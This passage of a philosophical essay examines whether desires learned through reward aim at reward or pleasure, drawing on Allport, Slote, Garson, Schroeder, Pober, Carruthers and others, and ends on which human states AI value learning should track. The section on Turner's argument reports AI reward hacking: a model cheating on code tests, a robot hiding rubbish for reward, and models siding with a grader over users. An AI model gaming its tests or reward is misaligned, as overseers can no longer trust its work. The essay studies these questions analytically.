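The father probably came to love his daughter partly through reward. Her smiles, and her warmth when she fell asleep on his shoulder, strengthened whatever he had been thinking and doing just before, and he ended up wanting her to be well. He could still want this for her sake, and not only as a way of getting more smiles and warmth. The opposing argument is that we came to care about things because they brought us reward, so reward is what we really care about.

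To conclude that a desire aims at reward because it was learned through reward is to treat the desire's cause as its goal. May objects to the same reasoning in arguments from evolution. We may get thirsty only because thirst helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but a thirsty person wants water, and people wanted water long before anyone had heard of genes.

May also discusses a version of this argument about upbringing. Adults use rewards and punishments to teach children to be kind, so perhaps kind people are still only after the rewards. He replies that children sometimes need such incentives, but this doesn't show that all kindness comes from them. Children as young as 14 months will help someone who seems to need it, and they have hardly had time to learn that helping is rewarded. An egoist could answer that we are born believing it is. But even if we learned all our concern for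 others through reward, it would still be unclear whether we want others to do well only to get rewards.

### Slote's argument from learning theory

The philosopher Michael Slote gave a more careful version of the argument in *An empirical basis for psychological egoism* (1964). He relied on behaviourist psychologists such as Clark Hull and B. F. Skinner, who explained motives by their history of reinforcement. His argument goes roughly like this:

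1. People start life with a few selfish drives, such as hunger, thirst and sex.
2. They acquire all their other motives because acting on those motives helped to satisfy the selfish drives.
3. If an acquired motive stopped bringing any such satisfaction, it would die out.
4. So acquired motives, including concern for others, are only means of satisfying the selfish drives.

Slote claimed only that the psychology of his day gave some reason to think this might be true, and May reports that Slote seems to reject egoism in his later work.

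The third premise makes this argument better than the simple argument from origins, because it concerns what a motive depends on now, not just where it came from. May objects mostly to the first two premises. Some helpful behaviour seems to be unlearned, and psychologists have largely abandoned behaviourism. But the theory of prediction errors has revived the idea that reward builds motives, so a reply to Slote that doesn't depend on rejecting his psychology would be better.

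### Can a motive outlive its rewards?

Allport (1937) opposed the third premise long before Slote wrote. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, he argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, just as a full-grown tree no longer depends on its seed. A sailor may first love the sea because it earns him a living. Years later, as a rich banker, he no longer needs the sea but longs for it more than ever. Or a woman may have a child she doesn't want, and look after him only because she fears the neighbours and the law. With practice she comes to love him, and she sticks by him even when he grows up to be a criminal who drains her savings and the neighbours criticize her for indulging him.

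Allport's evidence from animals is less convincing than these stories. Rats that had learned a task while hungry often kept performing it after they had eaten their fill. In another experiment, a researcher twice put collodion, a liquid that dries into a film, on rats' ears. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still cleaning their ears unusually often, though their ears showed no irritation under a microscope. But both behaviors may well be habits of the kind that outcome devaluation reveals. If so, they don't show that the rats still wanted anything.

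The banker is a better example, but the prediction-error rule can explain him too. A learned value changes only when experience contradicts it. If he never goes back to sea, he never has a disappointing voyage that could weaken his longing. Only a person who kept acting on a motive that brought no reward at all would refute the third premise. The mother comes closest, but her son may be affectionate now and then, or she may dread the guilt of abandoning him. Nobody can cut a person off from every possible reward, so the premise is hard to test.

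The psychologist William McDougall had raised a different problem for views like Allport's. If a means can turn into a motive, our most practised skills should be our strongest motives, but people rarely walk or get dressed for the sake of it. Allport replied that only unfinished skills motivate us. A toddler walks for the sake of walking, and a learner driver longs to master the car, but both lose this motive once the skill is automatic. He thought art, science and love last as motives because nobody perfects them. This can't be the whole explanation, because Allport admits in a footnote that some people still enjoy walking and talking for their own sake.

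### From what sustains a desire to what it is for

Even if Slote's third premise is true, his conclusion follows only with a further, unstated premise, that a motive aims at whatever keeps it going. No similar principle holds elsewhere. A woman will gradually forget French if she never speaks it, so conversation sustains her knowledge of the word "chien", but the word still means "dog".

People also lose an instrumental desire as soon as they stop believing that its object will get them what they want. The father would lose interest in the pharmacy's hours once he believed the medicine was useless, without making several wasted trips first. So if concern for others gradually faded when its rewards stopped, that wouldn't show that it was a means to those rewards. Egoists would need to show that it disappears as soon as people *believe* the rewards will stop.

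LaFollette (1988), in *The Truth in Psychological Egoism*, accepts something like Slote's third premise but still rejects egoism. He claims that people keep doing something only if it satisfies what they see as their self-interest, but that this satisfaction need not be their motive. A woman who cooks a special meal to make her husband happy will usually be pleased as well. To find out her motive, we should ask whether she would have cooked it knowing that this time it would bring her no satisfaction.

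LaFollette also points out that people can learn to find satisfaction in very different lives. With the tastes they had, Mother Teresa would have been miserable organizing corporate takeovers, as would J. Paul Getty Jr. nursing lepers. But if either could have learned to enjoy many kinds of life, the wish for satisfaction can't explain why they chose the ones they did. An egoist might answer that people choose whatever they expect to satisfy them soonest, given the tastes they already have, but the egoist would still have to explain those tastes.

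His thesis is about what people do repeatedly, so a single sacrifice doesn't refute it. A soldier who dies by throwing himself on a grenade, for example, can't repeat the act.

### Garson's case for reinforcement hedonism

Garson developed reinforcement hedonism in response to a remark by LaFollette. According to this view, people can intrinsically desire anything, but an intrinsic desire persists only because it is associated with pleasure. Garson compares a person's intrinsic desires to a population under natural selection, where those associated with pleasure survive and the others disappear. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, partly because desires don't reproduce.

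Garson thinks this view has the advantage of letting both sides of an old dispute be right. Butler thought that pleasure is usually a by-product of getting something we wanted for itself. Bentham wrote that nature has put mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". If pleasure determines which desires survive, it could govern us in Bentham's sense without being what we want. Reconciling the two makes the view appealing, but is only weak evidence for it, since Butler, Bentham or both could be wrong. Garson's other argument is based on Dickinson's theory of how feelings change the worth of a goal.

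One objection Garson considers is that his view is hedonism in name only. He answers that hedonism's central claim is that our concern for others depends on its real or supposed effect on our own pleasure, and would end if that link were broken. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it could mislead people, because hedonists such as Clarke wanted to show that nobody wants another person's happiness for its own sake, whereas a reinforcement hedonist can accept that many people do.

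Garson responds to the worry that his view is true by definition. He says a desire could conceivably persist without pleasure, as an addict's might if drug use had sensitized the dopamine system. This shows that the view isn't a tautology, but only by describing a way it could be false. If Robinson and Berridge are right about addiction, something like this may already happen in addicts.

One might also object to reinforcement hedonism using Sober and Wilson's evolutionary argument. Garson answers that the argument's assumption that both kinds of mind use the same amount of energy doesn't hold here, because a mind that maintains desires through pleasure would have different machinery from one that maintains them in some other way. This seems right, but it gives us no reason to think that evolution favored pleasure.

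Garson thinks the most serious objection to his view is that pleasure may not be the only thing that sustains desires. If helping homeless people were always painful, a person might well stop wanting to do it, and if it were always pleasant, the desire might grow. But something else could also keep the desire going. Garson concedes that he has no argument against this and says experiments must settle it. He adds that traditional hedonists should welcome his view because it keeps their intuitions and avoids their problems, but this gives other people no reason to believe that only pleasure sustains desires. Pleasure quite plausibly helps to sustain many desires, but the claim that nothing else does is much stronger, and Allport's mother would be a good case to test it on.

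### Turner's argument about artificial learners

AI researchers have had a similar argument about programs that learn from reward. Many assumed that a capable program trained this way would want reward, and might seize control of whatever supplied it. Turner disputed this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

In one of the simplest training methods, the program tries an action and then adjusts its internal settings $\theta$ by

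$$\Delta\theta = \text{rate} \times \text{reward} \times \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{action} \mid \text{situation}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that it takes that action in that situation. The last factor is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and the reward determines how far the settings move. Suppose a robot can either pick up a piece of rubbish or drive past it, and has one adjustable score for each option. It starts with a 50% chance of each, picks the rubbish up, and gets a reward of 1. With a rate of 1, its chance of picking up rubbish next time rises to about 73%. The robot doesn't need any idea of reward for this to happen.

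Now suppose the robot discovers that a person rewards it by pressing a button, and that it could press the button itself. Turner questions whether it would want to, since training has strengthened its thoughts about rubbish but never any thoughts about the button. Pressing the button would also change what the robot cares about, and its concern for rubbish gives it a reason to avoid that. Turner suggests that people avoid "wireheading", or stimulating their own reward systems directly, for a similar reason. Someone who cares about dogs, for example, doesn't want to end up caring only about a reward signal.

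Turner argues that selecting programs that get a lot of reward need not produce programs that want it, just as natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes but didn't produce people who want above all to do so. Also, if the robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for wanting to reach the goal, or to reach red things, as for wanting reward.

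This shows that selection for reward doesn't guarantee a desire for reward, but such a desire may still be likely. If the person with the button sometimes rewards a robot that has merely hidden the rubbish, a robot that aims at reward will get more of it than one that aims at a clean room. A clever enough program might then come to aim at reward, particularly if it can often gain by doing so.

In September 2023, Turner also added a note restricting the argument to "model-free policy gradient" training, which adjusts a program's actions directly, as in the robot example, without building in a model of the world for planning. Even this restriction may not be enough, since a program trained this way could still learn to plan, and could plan to get reward. The essay also leaves open what happens with language models, which learn from text before they receive any reward. That text discusses rewards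 and graders, so the models already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen.

Researchers have disagreed about what the essay established and how much of it was new. Turner was unsure who first had the idea, and acknowledged that the earlier post *Utility ≠ Reward* had distinguished what trains a program from what the program pursues. Turner goes further by denying that reward expresses a goal at all. Olli Järviniemi reviewed the essay favourably, later withdrew the review, and then reinstated it with a clarification. He agrees with Turner that reward is not by definition what a program pursues, but thinks some programs may very well pursue it.

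Turner also reports an argument with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had told a workshop that this kind of training produces programs that maximize reward. A commenter suggested that Bengio meant only that the training process searches for such programs, while Turner was talking about the goals of the resulting programs. Turner didn't think Bengio meant that. But the two claims are easy to confuse, as are what sustains a father's love and what the father wants.

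Recent language models provide some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Järviniemi counts Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheated on the automatic tests for its code, as a real case of reward-seeking. Turner, posting as TurnTrout, argues that OpenAI's models aim at things like passing the tests, and that this differs from aiming at reward. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) similarly separates exploiting a badly chosen reward from cheating at a task, though a commenter on Turner's *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* doubts that this kind of distinction is very natural. In a more direct test, OpenAI researchers train a model on invented documents that say the grader rewards one way of writing loops in code, while the user, the company's leadership or a fictional EU law favors another. The model can't satisfy both, so its choice shows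 whose preference it follows. But even a model that sided with the grader might want to please the grader rather than want reward itself.

### An agent whose desires something else edits

Unlike Turner's robot, people imagine possible futures and choose between plans, and their brains seem to predict how rewarding each plan would be. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes argues that this doesn't show that people aim at reward.

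Byrnes imagines an agent called DEDRA, who starts with no desires, and a demon that can edit them. The demon sees the reward signal and how far DEDRA thinks her desires are being met. If she gives a situation 10 points and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon makes that kind of situation less attractive to her. But it doesn't understand the world or what her desires are about. It follows crude rules, such as changing the appeal of whatever she is thinking about at the time. DEDRA does all the planning, and she can't look up how much reward something will bring before she tries it.

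DEDRA and the demon together tend to get more and more reward, but DEDRA herself wants whatever the demon has made attractive to her, such as food or her friends' company. Byrnes thinks people are roughly like this, with the hypothalamus and brainstem doing much of what the demon does. If so, the claim that the father is "really" after reward is at best true of the whole system, not of the part that thinks about his daughter and makes plans for her.

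DEDRA may use her points only to compare plans, just as someone can choose between two hotels by their ratings without wanting a rating. So even if the points are themselves estimates of reward, and she is in a sense choosing the plan with the most expected reward, it doesn't follow that she wants reward.

DEDRA could also find out about the demon. Byrnes would not mind if the brainstem replaced a preference for chocolate ice cream with one for strawberry, but would mind very much if it gradually removed a parent's love for their children. Someone who wanted only reward should accept either change if the new desires were at least as rewarding. Byrnes's reason for refusing the second change is the same one the father had when a doctor offered him a passion for model railways.

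### Why the idea of reward may come too late

Once DEDRA knows that she has a reward signal, the demon could make that attractive to her as well. Byrnes thinks that this will often fail to happen, for a reason related to what psychologists call blocking. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts food, and a light then starts to come on with the tone, the rat learns little about the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. A simple rule describes this:

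$$\text{change} = \text{rate} \times (\text{reward} - \text{total prediction}).$$

The total prediction is the sum of the values of everything the animal is attending to, and each of those values changes by the same amount.

Suppose that eating candy gives a child a reward of 1, and that the rate is 0.5. The value of candy climbs until it is almost 1, as the light's did in the juice example. Years later she learns in biology that candy causes a certain signal in her brain. The next time she eats some, she thinks about both the candy and the signal. The total prediction is about 1 + 0 = 1, so the signal's value changes by about 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. She doesn't come to want the signal, however often she thinks about it when she eats candy.

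The result would be different if she had not already learned to predict the reward:

| What she already values | Reward | Error | Value the idea of the signal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candy at 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Candy at 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Candy at 1, but this piece contains a drug | 5 | 4 | 2 |

This would also explain Steinberg and colleagues' result. Activating the rats' dopamine neurons apparently supplied the error that the expected reward no longer produced.

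Blocking may explain why hardly anyone wants dopamine for its own sake, but it is a weaker reply to hedonism. A child can notice that candy feels good without knowing any biology. If the good feeling counts as a cue in its own right, it is present from the first piece, so candy has no earlier link to reward that could block it. The feeling is also present when she has a warm bath or hears a song she likes. Suppose she has the candy, the bath and the song once each, in that order, and each gives a reward of 1. After the candy, the feeling and the candy each have a learned value of 0.5. The bath then raises the feeling's value to 0.75, and the song raises it to 0.875, while the bath itself gains a value of only 0.25 and the song 0.125. By this calculation, she should come to value feeling good more than any of the things that make her feel good.

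Turner makes a similar point about programs that learn many different tasks. Every task could strengthen thoughts about reward, while thoughts about a particular task gain strength only from that task. Byrnes partly answers this by suggesting that credit may go mainly to what comes just before the surprise. The thought of candy comes before the reward, whereas the pleasure comes with it or afterwards. But people also look forward to pleasure, and that thought can come before the reward too. So learning from reward could easily make pleasure one of the things people want, but it doesn't imply that they want only pleasure.

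### When people do come to want reward

People seem to want pleasure to some extent. Turner guesses that most people who aren't very hungry would rather have the pleasure of eating a pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive for reward, which means wanting more of it when other things are equal, from a strong drive, which means caring about nothing else. If we treat reward and pleasure as roughly the same, which Byrnes doubts is quite right, almost everyone has the weak drive, but almost nobody has the strong drive, which psychological hedonism requires everyone to have.

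Direct experience can strengthen the drive. A drug or an electrode may produce far more reward than anything the person has learned to predict, as in the last row of the table, so whatever is on his mind at the time could become very attractive. Usually this will be the drug or the button, which is why an addict can crave cocaine without ever having thought about a reward signal. Simply knowing about the reward seems to have much less effect. Most people who have never tried cocaine have heard that it is intensely pleasurable, but they don't crave it. (They have also heard that it is dangerous, so this isn't a perfect test.)

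Thinking about pleasure may also affect what people learn to desire. Someone who orders a pizza while thinking about his friends will tend to strengthen his interest in his friends. If he orders it while thinking how good it will feel, and it does feel good, he strengthens the habit of choosing things for how they will feel. Someone who often thinks this way could gradually become more of a hedonist. If so, the desire for pleasure is partly learned, and some people may have much more of it than others.

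## Theories that explain desire by reward or by pleasure

Whether the father wants anything besides pleasure depends partly on what a desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is that desiring something means being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. On this view, the father's desire for his daughter to recover is his disposition to give her the medicine, ring the hospital and do anything else he thinks will help.

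A tendency to bring something about doesn't seem to be enough for wanting it. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds turned off, though he gets no pleasure from it, doesn't want to hear anything and sees no point in it. It may also be possible to want something without any tendency to bring it about. Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who care deeply about the local weather but can't act at all. Examples like these have encouraged some philosophers to define desire by reward or pleasure instead. They disagree about whether such a definition allows people to want anything other than reward or pleasure.

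### Morillo's reward event

In *The Reward Event and Motivation* (1990), the philosopher Carolyn Morillo based a form of hedonism on neuroscience. As the encyclopedia summarizes it, her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Desires explain actions, so a desire must be something other than a tendency to act.
2. An episode of pleasure is the release of dopamine by the brain's reward system. This is the "reward event".
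3. Together with beliefs, the same event causes us to act.
4. So episodes of pleasure do the work of desires, and desires are episodes of pleasure.

The first premise is reasonable. If the father's desire for his daughter to recover were only a tendency to do things like giving her medicine, saying that he gave her the medicine because he wanted her to recover would tell us little. Morillo concludes that we intrinsically desire the reward event and want other things because they lead to it. On this theory, the father wants his daughter's recovery only as a means. In her book *Contingent Creatures* (1995), Morillo also defends the claim that pleasure is the only intrinsic good in our lives, apart from moral goods.

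The second premise now looks false. Some drugs cause pleasure without acting through the reward system, and rats with almost no dopamine still "liked" sugar. In Morillo's favor, dopamine activity tends to accompany pleasure, and drugs or electrodes that stimulate the reward system can cause pleasure. But we would expect the same if dopamine were just one of the normal causes of pleasure.

Even if all of Morillo's premises were true, they would not show that we want the reward event. They describe what a desire is and what it does, whereas hedonism is a claim about what we desire. If someone's fear of dogs turned out to be activity in her amygdala, she would still be afraid of dogs, not of her amygdala. To conclude that we want the reward event because it moves us, Morillo must also assume that we want whatever moves us, and there is no good reason to accept that. Garson's distinction between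 the content of a desire and the mechanism that maintains it reveals a similar gap.

The timing is also a problem. If a reward event makes the father ring the hospital, it has happened by the time he picks up the phone, so he can't be ringing to bring it about. Morillo could say that the father is ringing to get another reward event, which he will have if the news is good. That may be true, but it is the traditional claim that people act for the sake of pleasure they expect, and the discovery that a reward event moved him doesn't support it.

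Sripada (2013), in *Hedonism, egoism, and human motivational architecture*, draws the opposite conclusion from research on the reward system. He argues that the system's function is learning, and uses this to challenge hedonism. If he is right, a reward event could change what people want without itself being something they want.

### Desire as what drives learning

Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) uses the same method as Morillo but reaches a very different theory. Both treat desire as a natural kind, like water. We pick it out by its familiar effects, and science then discovers what it is. Schroeder agrees with Morillo that the dopamine system underlies the actions and pleasures, and some of the thoughts, that we associate with desire. But he thinks pleasure is only one effect of this system, and that learning is what the system itself produces.

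He and Nomy Arpaly developed the theory further in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). They hold that to desire P intrinsically is "to constitute P as a reward", where a reward is anything that triggers a certain kind of learning. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, explains this with their example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer. Juan steps back as his partner steps forward, and she smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he will be more likely to step back next time. The smile is then a reward in this sense, probably because it means that she approves and he intrinsically wants her approval.

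On this theory, Juan doesn't have to want a learning signal, or even know that he has learned anything. His brain only has to be set up so that the thought or sight of his partner's approval helps to produce the signal. This setup can exist while inactive, just as a light bulb can be connected to a switch that nobody has pressed. So even while the father is asleep, he still wants his daughter to recover. When a nurse tells him that she is improving, the signal strengthens his tendency to do whatever he has just been doing, such as ringing the ward early.

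This makes intrinsic desires real states of the brain, with causes and effects that scientists could study. It also allows them to vary widely, because people can desire anything they can perceive or think about. The father can intrinsically want his daughter to be well, his team to win and a war to end. He can also want pleasure, but it has no special status.

The theory needs a way to exclude things that people want only as means. In McDougle's experiment, abstract images seemed to act as rewards, though the participants surely didn't want them for their own sake. According to the review of Schroeder's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder requires that a representation be able to keep producing the signal independently of its links with other things. The images would fail this test after the experiment. The father's desire would pass it if news of his daughter's health still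 produced the signal after he had lost any hope of relief or company from her. This would be hard to check because, as with Allport's mother, nobody can cut him off from every possible reward.

The theory is attractive partly because it allows a desire to stay equally strong while its effects vary. At four in the morning the father may be slow to get up and may feel very little, but his desire for his daughter to recover is as strong as it was at noon. If the desire were only a tendency to act, it would be harder to explain why it hadn't weakened.

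Schroeder also argues that people can want things they can't affect, such as never to have been born. The father might want his daughter never to have fallen ill. Behme replies, in a review of Schroeder's book also titled *Three Faces of Desire*, that these may be wishes and not desires in the strict sense. This seems fair, and Schroeder's case for his theory doesn't depend much on such examples.

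### Objections to the learning theory

If desire is only a matter of learning, a creature could want sunny days without being pleased by the sun, bothered by clouds or inclined to do anything about either. That is hard to believe. Schroeder replies that science can show that the familiar effects of a thing aren't essential to it. Steam, for example, is water, although nobody can drink it or swim in it. But critics can reasonably doubt that desire is a natural kind as water is.

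The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Schroeder confuses two meanings of "reward". Part of his argument is that learning theory explains what a reward is, and that to be rewarded is to be given something one desires, so learning theory can explain what desire is. The first premise uses "reward" in its technical sense, but the second uses the everyday sense, in which people get rewards for effort or merit and repeat what they did because they expect another. This is a good objection to that argument, but Schroeder can still argue from the role of the dopamine system without relying on the word "reward".

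Schroeder's account of hunger is less plausible. He treats desires for food, which come and go with appetite, as means of serving a permanent, unconscious desire to keep blood sugar and similar things near their set points. The reviewer rightly finds it a stretch to say that this is all a hungry child wants for its own sake when reaching for a roll. The same objection applies to the thirsty man who knows nothing about his water balance. Schroeder's own theory also doesn't otherwise treat the causes of a desire as its object.

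The reviewer also notes that dopamine responds to novelty and uncertainty as well as reward, and that about 14% of dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to unpleasant things such as pain, at least when the animal might be able to control them. This is mainly a problem for Schroeder's view that pleasure represents an increase in how far one's desires are being met, a view that also doesn't fit well with pleasures that arrive exactly as expected. But these varied responses also make it harder to say which brain activity makes something a reward, and therefore an object of desire.

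### Expected and received reward

Pober describes the reward system as constantly producing two estimates, one of the reward a person is getting now and one of the reward they are about to get. Arpaly and Schroeder connect desire with received reward, but Pober thinks they should have connected it with expected reward.

Pober gives the examples of Marge and Homer. Marge thinks frog legs will be disgusting but tries one to avoid offending her host, and she loves it. Homer buys a chocolate bar he adored as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it much too sweet. If desire depends on received reward, it seems Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer didn't want the chocolate bar. Arpaly and Schroeder could answer that Marge always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do, while Homer wanted a taste he wrongly thought the bar would provide.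 Pober accepts that this is possible, but it is more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar and that Marge only came to want frog legs after tasting them.

On his revised theory, to desire P is for the reward system to predict that P will be rewarding. This prediction is not a belief, and it can show up in something like Homer's watering mouth. More precisely, a desire for P is a standing state in which signs of P can produce a learning signal. The father's brain responds to a better blood count or a cheerful nurse because it has connected these with his daughter's recovery, but he wants the recovery, not the signs or the signal.

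Pober's main argument is that a desire has to move us before we get what we want, but we receive the reward only afterwards. This is a strong argument if, as Pober assumes, an active desire is just a standing desire that something has switched on. Arpaly and Schroeder could deny that assumption. What the father's brain treats as a reward may have shaped its predictions through years of learning, and those predictions could move him now even if they aren't the desire itself.

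Arpaly and Schroeder also object to using predictions, because a prediction can be true or false and a desire can't. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content, such as that it will be sunny tomorrow, and differ only in whether we should change them to fit the world or change the world to fit them. This explains how someone can both predict and desire sun. But in Pober's theory, the prediction is that the sun will be *rewarding*. That prediction can be wrong, as Homer's was, so Pober seems committed to saying that desires can be mistaken.

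The two versions disagree most clearly about addiction. On Pober's reading of the evidence, addictive drugs make the brain predict too much reward from them without increasing the reward it receives. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that much of the force behind an addict's behaviour isn't part of his intrinsic desire. They think this makes him less blameworthy than someone driven just as strongly by desire alone. On the revised theory, the inflated prediction *is* the desire, so this excuse fails, though there may be others. Pober admits that he is translating the findings of Berridge and Robinson, who don't think these brain systems calculate expected and received reward.

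The revised theory fits better with how addicts plan and bargain to get a drug, which looks as if they want it very much. However, both sides agree about what the drugs do to the brain, so the dispute is largely about which state to call "desire". The father wants his daughter's recovery for its own sake on either version of the theory.

### A pleasant thought and a thought of pleasure

Hedonists can also define desire by pleasure without claiming that people always aim at pleasure. In 1863 John Stuart Mill wrote that we can desire a thing only "in proportion as the idea of it is pleasant". An idea can be pleasant without being an idea *of* pleasure. When the father pictures his daughter running about the garden, the thought may delight him even though it is entirely about her. Conversely, a seasick passenger will feel worse if he thinks about how much he would normally enjoy lobster.

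Traditional hedonists say that thoughts of future pleasure move us to act. But pleasant thoughts could move us whatever they are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) cites Moritz Schlick for the idea that pleasure generally draws us towards "ends it is pleasant to envision" rather than towards itself. The reviewer of Schroeder's book complains that Schroeder mostly argues against the traditional version and neglects this better one.

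Peter Carruthers has developed the idea in most detail. In *Peter Carruthers's "Human Motives"* (2024), a short introduction to his book, he accepts that pleasure and displeasure are the "common currency" of decisions. Someone who wants honey from a hive can weigh its sweetness against the stings because both come with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. Many people think this rules out altruism, because if a rescuer's choice depends on pleasure, it seems she must be saving a life to feel good or to avoid feeling bad.

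Carruthers, in *Human Motives*, denies that a person needs any belief about her future feelings in order to choose. *Pleasure and Desire* describes his account, in which the person imagines an option and its likely results, and the brain's evaluative systems respond at once with some pleasure or displeasure. This feeling becomes part of the thought and makes the option attractive or repulsive. He takes a desire to be a thought of an action or outcome that includes pleasure.

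He doesn't think this is enough to establish altruism, because the resulting thought, as he describes it, is in effect a thought of a future pleasant event. If "pleasant" means only that the event will feel good in a certain way, then that feeling is what attracts the rescuer, and hedonism is true. So the case for altruism depends on what pleasure is. Carruthers (2018), in *Valence and Value*, thinks only two accounts are general enough to cover pains, moods, emotions and desires. Either pleasure is an intrinsic quality of experience, or it represents something as good, roughly as vision represents a tomato as red.

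He prefers the second account. On this account, the pleasure of eating a ripe strawberry represents the strawberry as good, and the pleasure of imagining a rescue represents the rescue as good. The rescuer acts because saving the life strikes her as worth doing for its own sake. The father's pleasure at the thought of his daughter in the garden also represents her recovery as good. The father can therefore want her recovery for her sake, even though he wouldn't be moved if he felt nothing.

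Carruthers's view also offers a different explanation of the man who feels horror at the thought of leaving his children for the experience machine. Sober and Wilson suggested that he might refuse just to make the horror stop. If Carruthers is right, the horror may be how abandoning his children looks bad to him, and he refuses because of what the horror represents, not to get rid of it. People may still sometimes act to escape an unpleasant feeling, but a hedonist can't treat the feeling alone as evidence of that motive.

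Altruism may not depend on the representational account of pleasure. If pleasure only gives a thought its power to move us, and isn't part of what the thought is about, pleasure needn't be our goal, whatever its nature. Morillo's critics can give the same reply. Carruthers needs his account of pleasure mainly because he builds pleasure into what the thought represents.

Carruthers's account also has a strange consequence. To explain how pleasure could represent value correctly or incorrectly, he identifies that value with adaptive value, which is roughly what helps an organism pass on its genes and those of its relatives. Suppose the father's daughter is adopted. Her recovery may do nothing for his genes, so his pleasure at it would seem to be a mistake. Carruthers can reply that pleasure doesn't present adaptive value *as* adaptive value, and that the father just finds her recovery good.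 This protects the father's altruism, but his pleasure would still seem to misrepresent the value of her recovery.

The evidence on "wanting" is a more direct challenge, because it suggests that cues can attract people without any matching pleasure. Carruthers allows that desires also include an automatic urge to act, but he thinks this urge affects deliberate choice only indirectly, because resisting it takes effort and effort is unpleasant. It isn't obvious that this could explain why an addict spends weeks planning how to get a drug, unless the thought of the drug is also pleasant or the thought of going without it is unpleasant.

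### Smithies's hedonic theory

Smithies's *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* also defines desire by pleasant thoughts, but drops the connection with choice. On this theory, to desire something is to feel, or be disposed to feel, pleasure when you imagine having it or displeasure when you imagine its absence. The pleasure or displeasure has to be in what you imagine. If thinking about rain happened to give you a pleasant tingle in your toes, it wouldn't follow that you wanted rain.

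Strawson suggested that a desire is a disposition to feel pleased when you *believe* you have got what you want. Smithies objects with the example of Charlotte, who wants to watch a rare sport but would lose all interest if she learned whether she was going to see it. She isn't disposed to be pleased by the news, yet she enjoys imagining the game now.

Smithies gives three arguments for the theory:

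- **Self-knowledge.** You can usually tell whether you want another glass of wine without studying your own behaviour. You imagine having one and notice how you feel. If a desire were only a tendency to act, it would be harder to explain how you know about it in this way.
- **Reasons.** Intrinsic desires seem to give people some reason to act, but the man with the radios has no reason to turn them on. Smithies thinks this is because he takes no pleasure in the thought of their being on.
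- **Counterexamples.** The Weather Watchers want sunshine because they enjoy imagining it, even though they can do nothing about it. The man with the radios does not want what he pursues.

Under this theory, the father can want his daughter's recovery for its own sake, because he enjoys the prospect of her being well and hates the prospect of her getting worse. If he is too depressed to feel either, the depression may be blocking a disposition he still has. Smithies adds that parents can enjoy looking after their children without doing it for the enjoyment, so a hedonic theory of desire doesn't imply psychological hedonism.

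This definition may seem to give people too many desires. For example, a man may enjoy daydreaming about leaving his family to live alone in the woods, yet insist that he doesn't want to. Smithies answers that the man probably does want to leave a little, but wants much more strongly to stay. The definition doesn't imply that people who enjoy horror films want the murders they imagine, because they can enjoy the fear without taking any pleasure in the murders.

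A more serious worry is that the definition may exclude too much. The philosopher Fred Feldman describes a man who wants to do his duty but takes no pleasure in doing it or in the thought of it. Smithies replies that such a man doesn't want to do his duty, and does it only because he believes it is right. On this view, if Berridge's rats work for food without finding the prospect pleasant, they too have motivation but no desire. The definition also has the strange implication that an addict who plans for weeks to get a drug doesn't want it, if he takes no pleasure in the thought of it and no displeasure in the thought of going without.

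This way of answering also makes the theory difficult to test. Whenever someone pursues a thing without any such feeling about it, Smithies can deny that the person desires it. Carruthers's theory is hard to test for another reason, since he thinks pleasure can be unconscious. Still, some findings would count against each theory:

| Theory | Can people intrinsically desire things other than pleasure? | What would count against it |
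|---|---|---|
| Morillo | No, only the reward event | Pleasure without the reward event, which rats lacking dopamine already seem to show |
| Schroeder and Arpaly | Yes, anything they can represent | Someone who clearly wants a thing for its own sake, though getting it never produces a learning signal |
| Pober | Yes, anything the reward system predicts will be rewarding | Someone whose intrinsic desire moves him while his reward system predicts no reward from its object |
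| Carruthers | Yes, including the good of others | People who weigh up options and choose with no pleasure or displeasure, conscious or unconscious, at any of them |
| Smithies | Yes, anything they can imagine with pleasure | People who know they want something but have no disposition to feel anything when they imagine having it or going without |

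## Which human states should count as values?

An engineer who wants an AI system to learn what people value has to decide which human states it should look for. Most researchers have chosen preferences. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), this is true in both the theory and the practice of the field, even where people write of "reward" or "utility" instead. But people treat things as valuable in many ways, and a system could reach very different conclusions about the same person depending on which states it looked for.

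### One smoker, six answers

Ana is a translator who smokes twenty cigarettes a day. She has tried to quit three times and wishes she didn't want to smoke. She loves her work, though much of it is slow and frustrating. The table adapts Butlin's list of sources from which a system might infer her values, and adds what it would probably find in each.

| Where the system looks | Cigarettes | Translating |
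|---|---|---|
| Choices | She buys a packet every day | She does it every weekday, but she also gets paid |
| Desires | She wants one now, and wants to stop wanting them | She wants to do it well for its own sake |
| Value judgements | Bad for her | Worth doing |
| Learned values in the brain | High, especially when she sees a lighter | Probably high, especially when a hard sentence is nearly right |
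| Innate reward function | Does not include smoking, though nicotine acts on the reward system | Does not include translating, though it may include learning and approval |
| Pleasure | Strong for the first of the day, faint for the rest | Occasional, with long dull stretches |

A system that relied on her choices would keep her supplied with cigarettes, and one that relied on her judgements would help her quit. One that relied on her momentary pleasure might let her keep the first cigarette of the day and find her an easier job.

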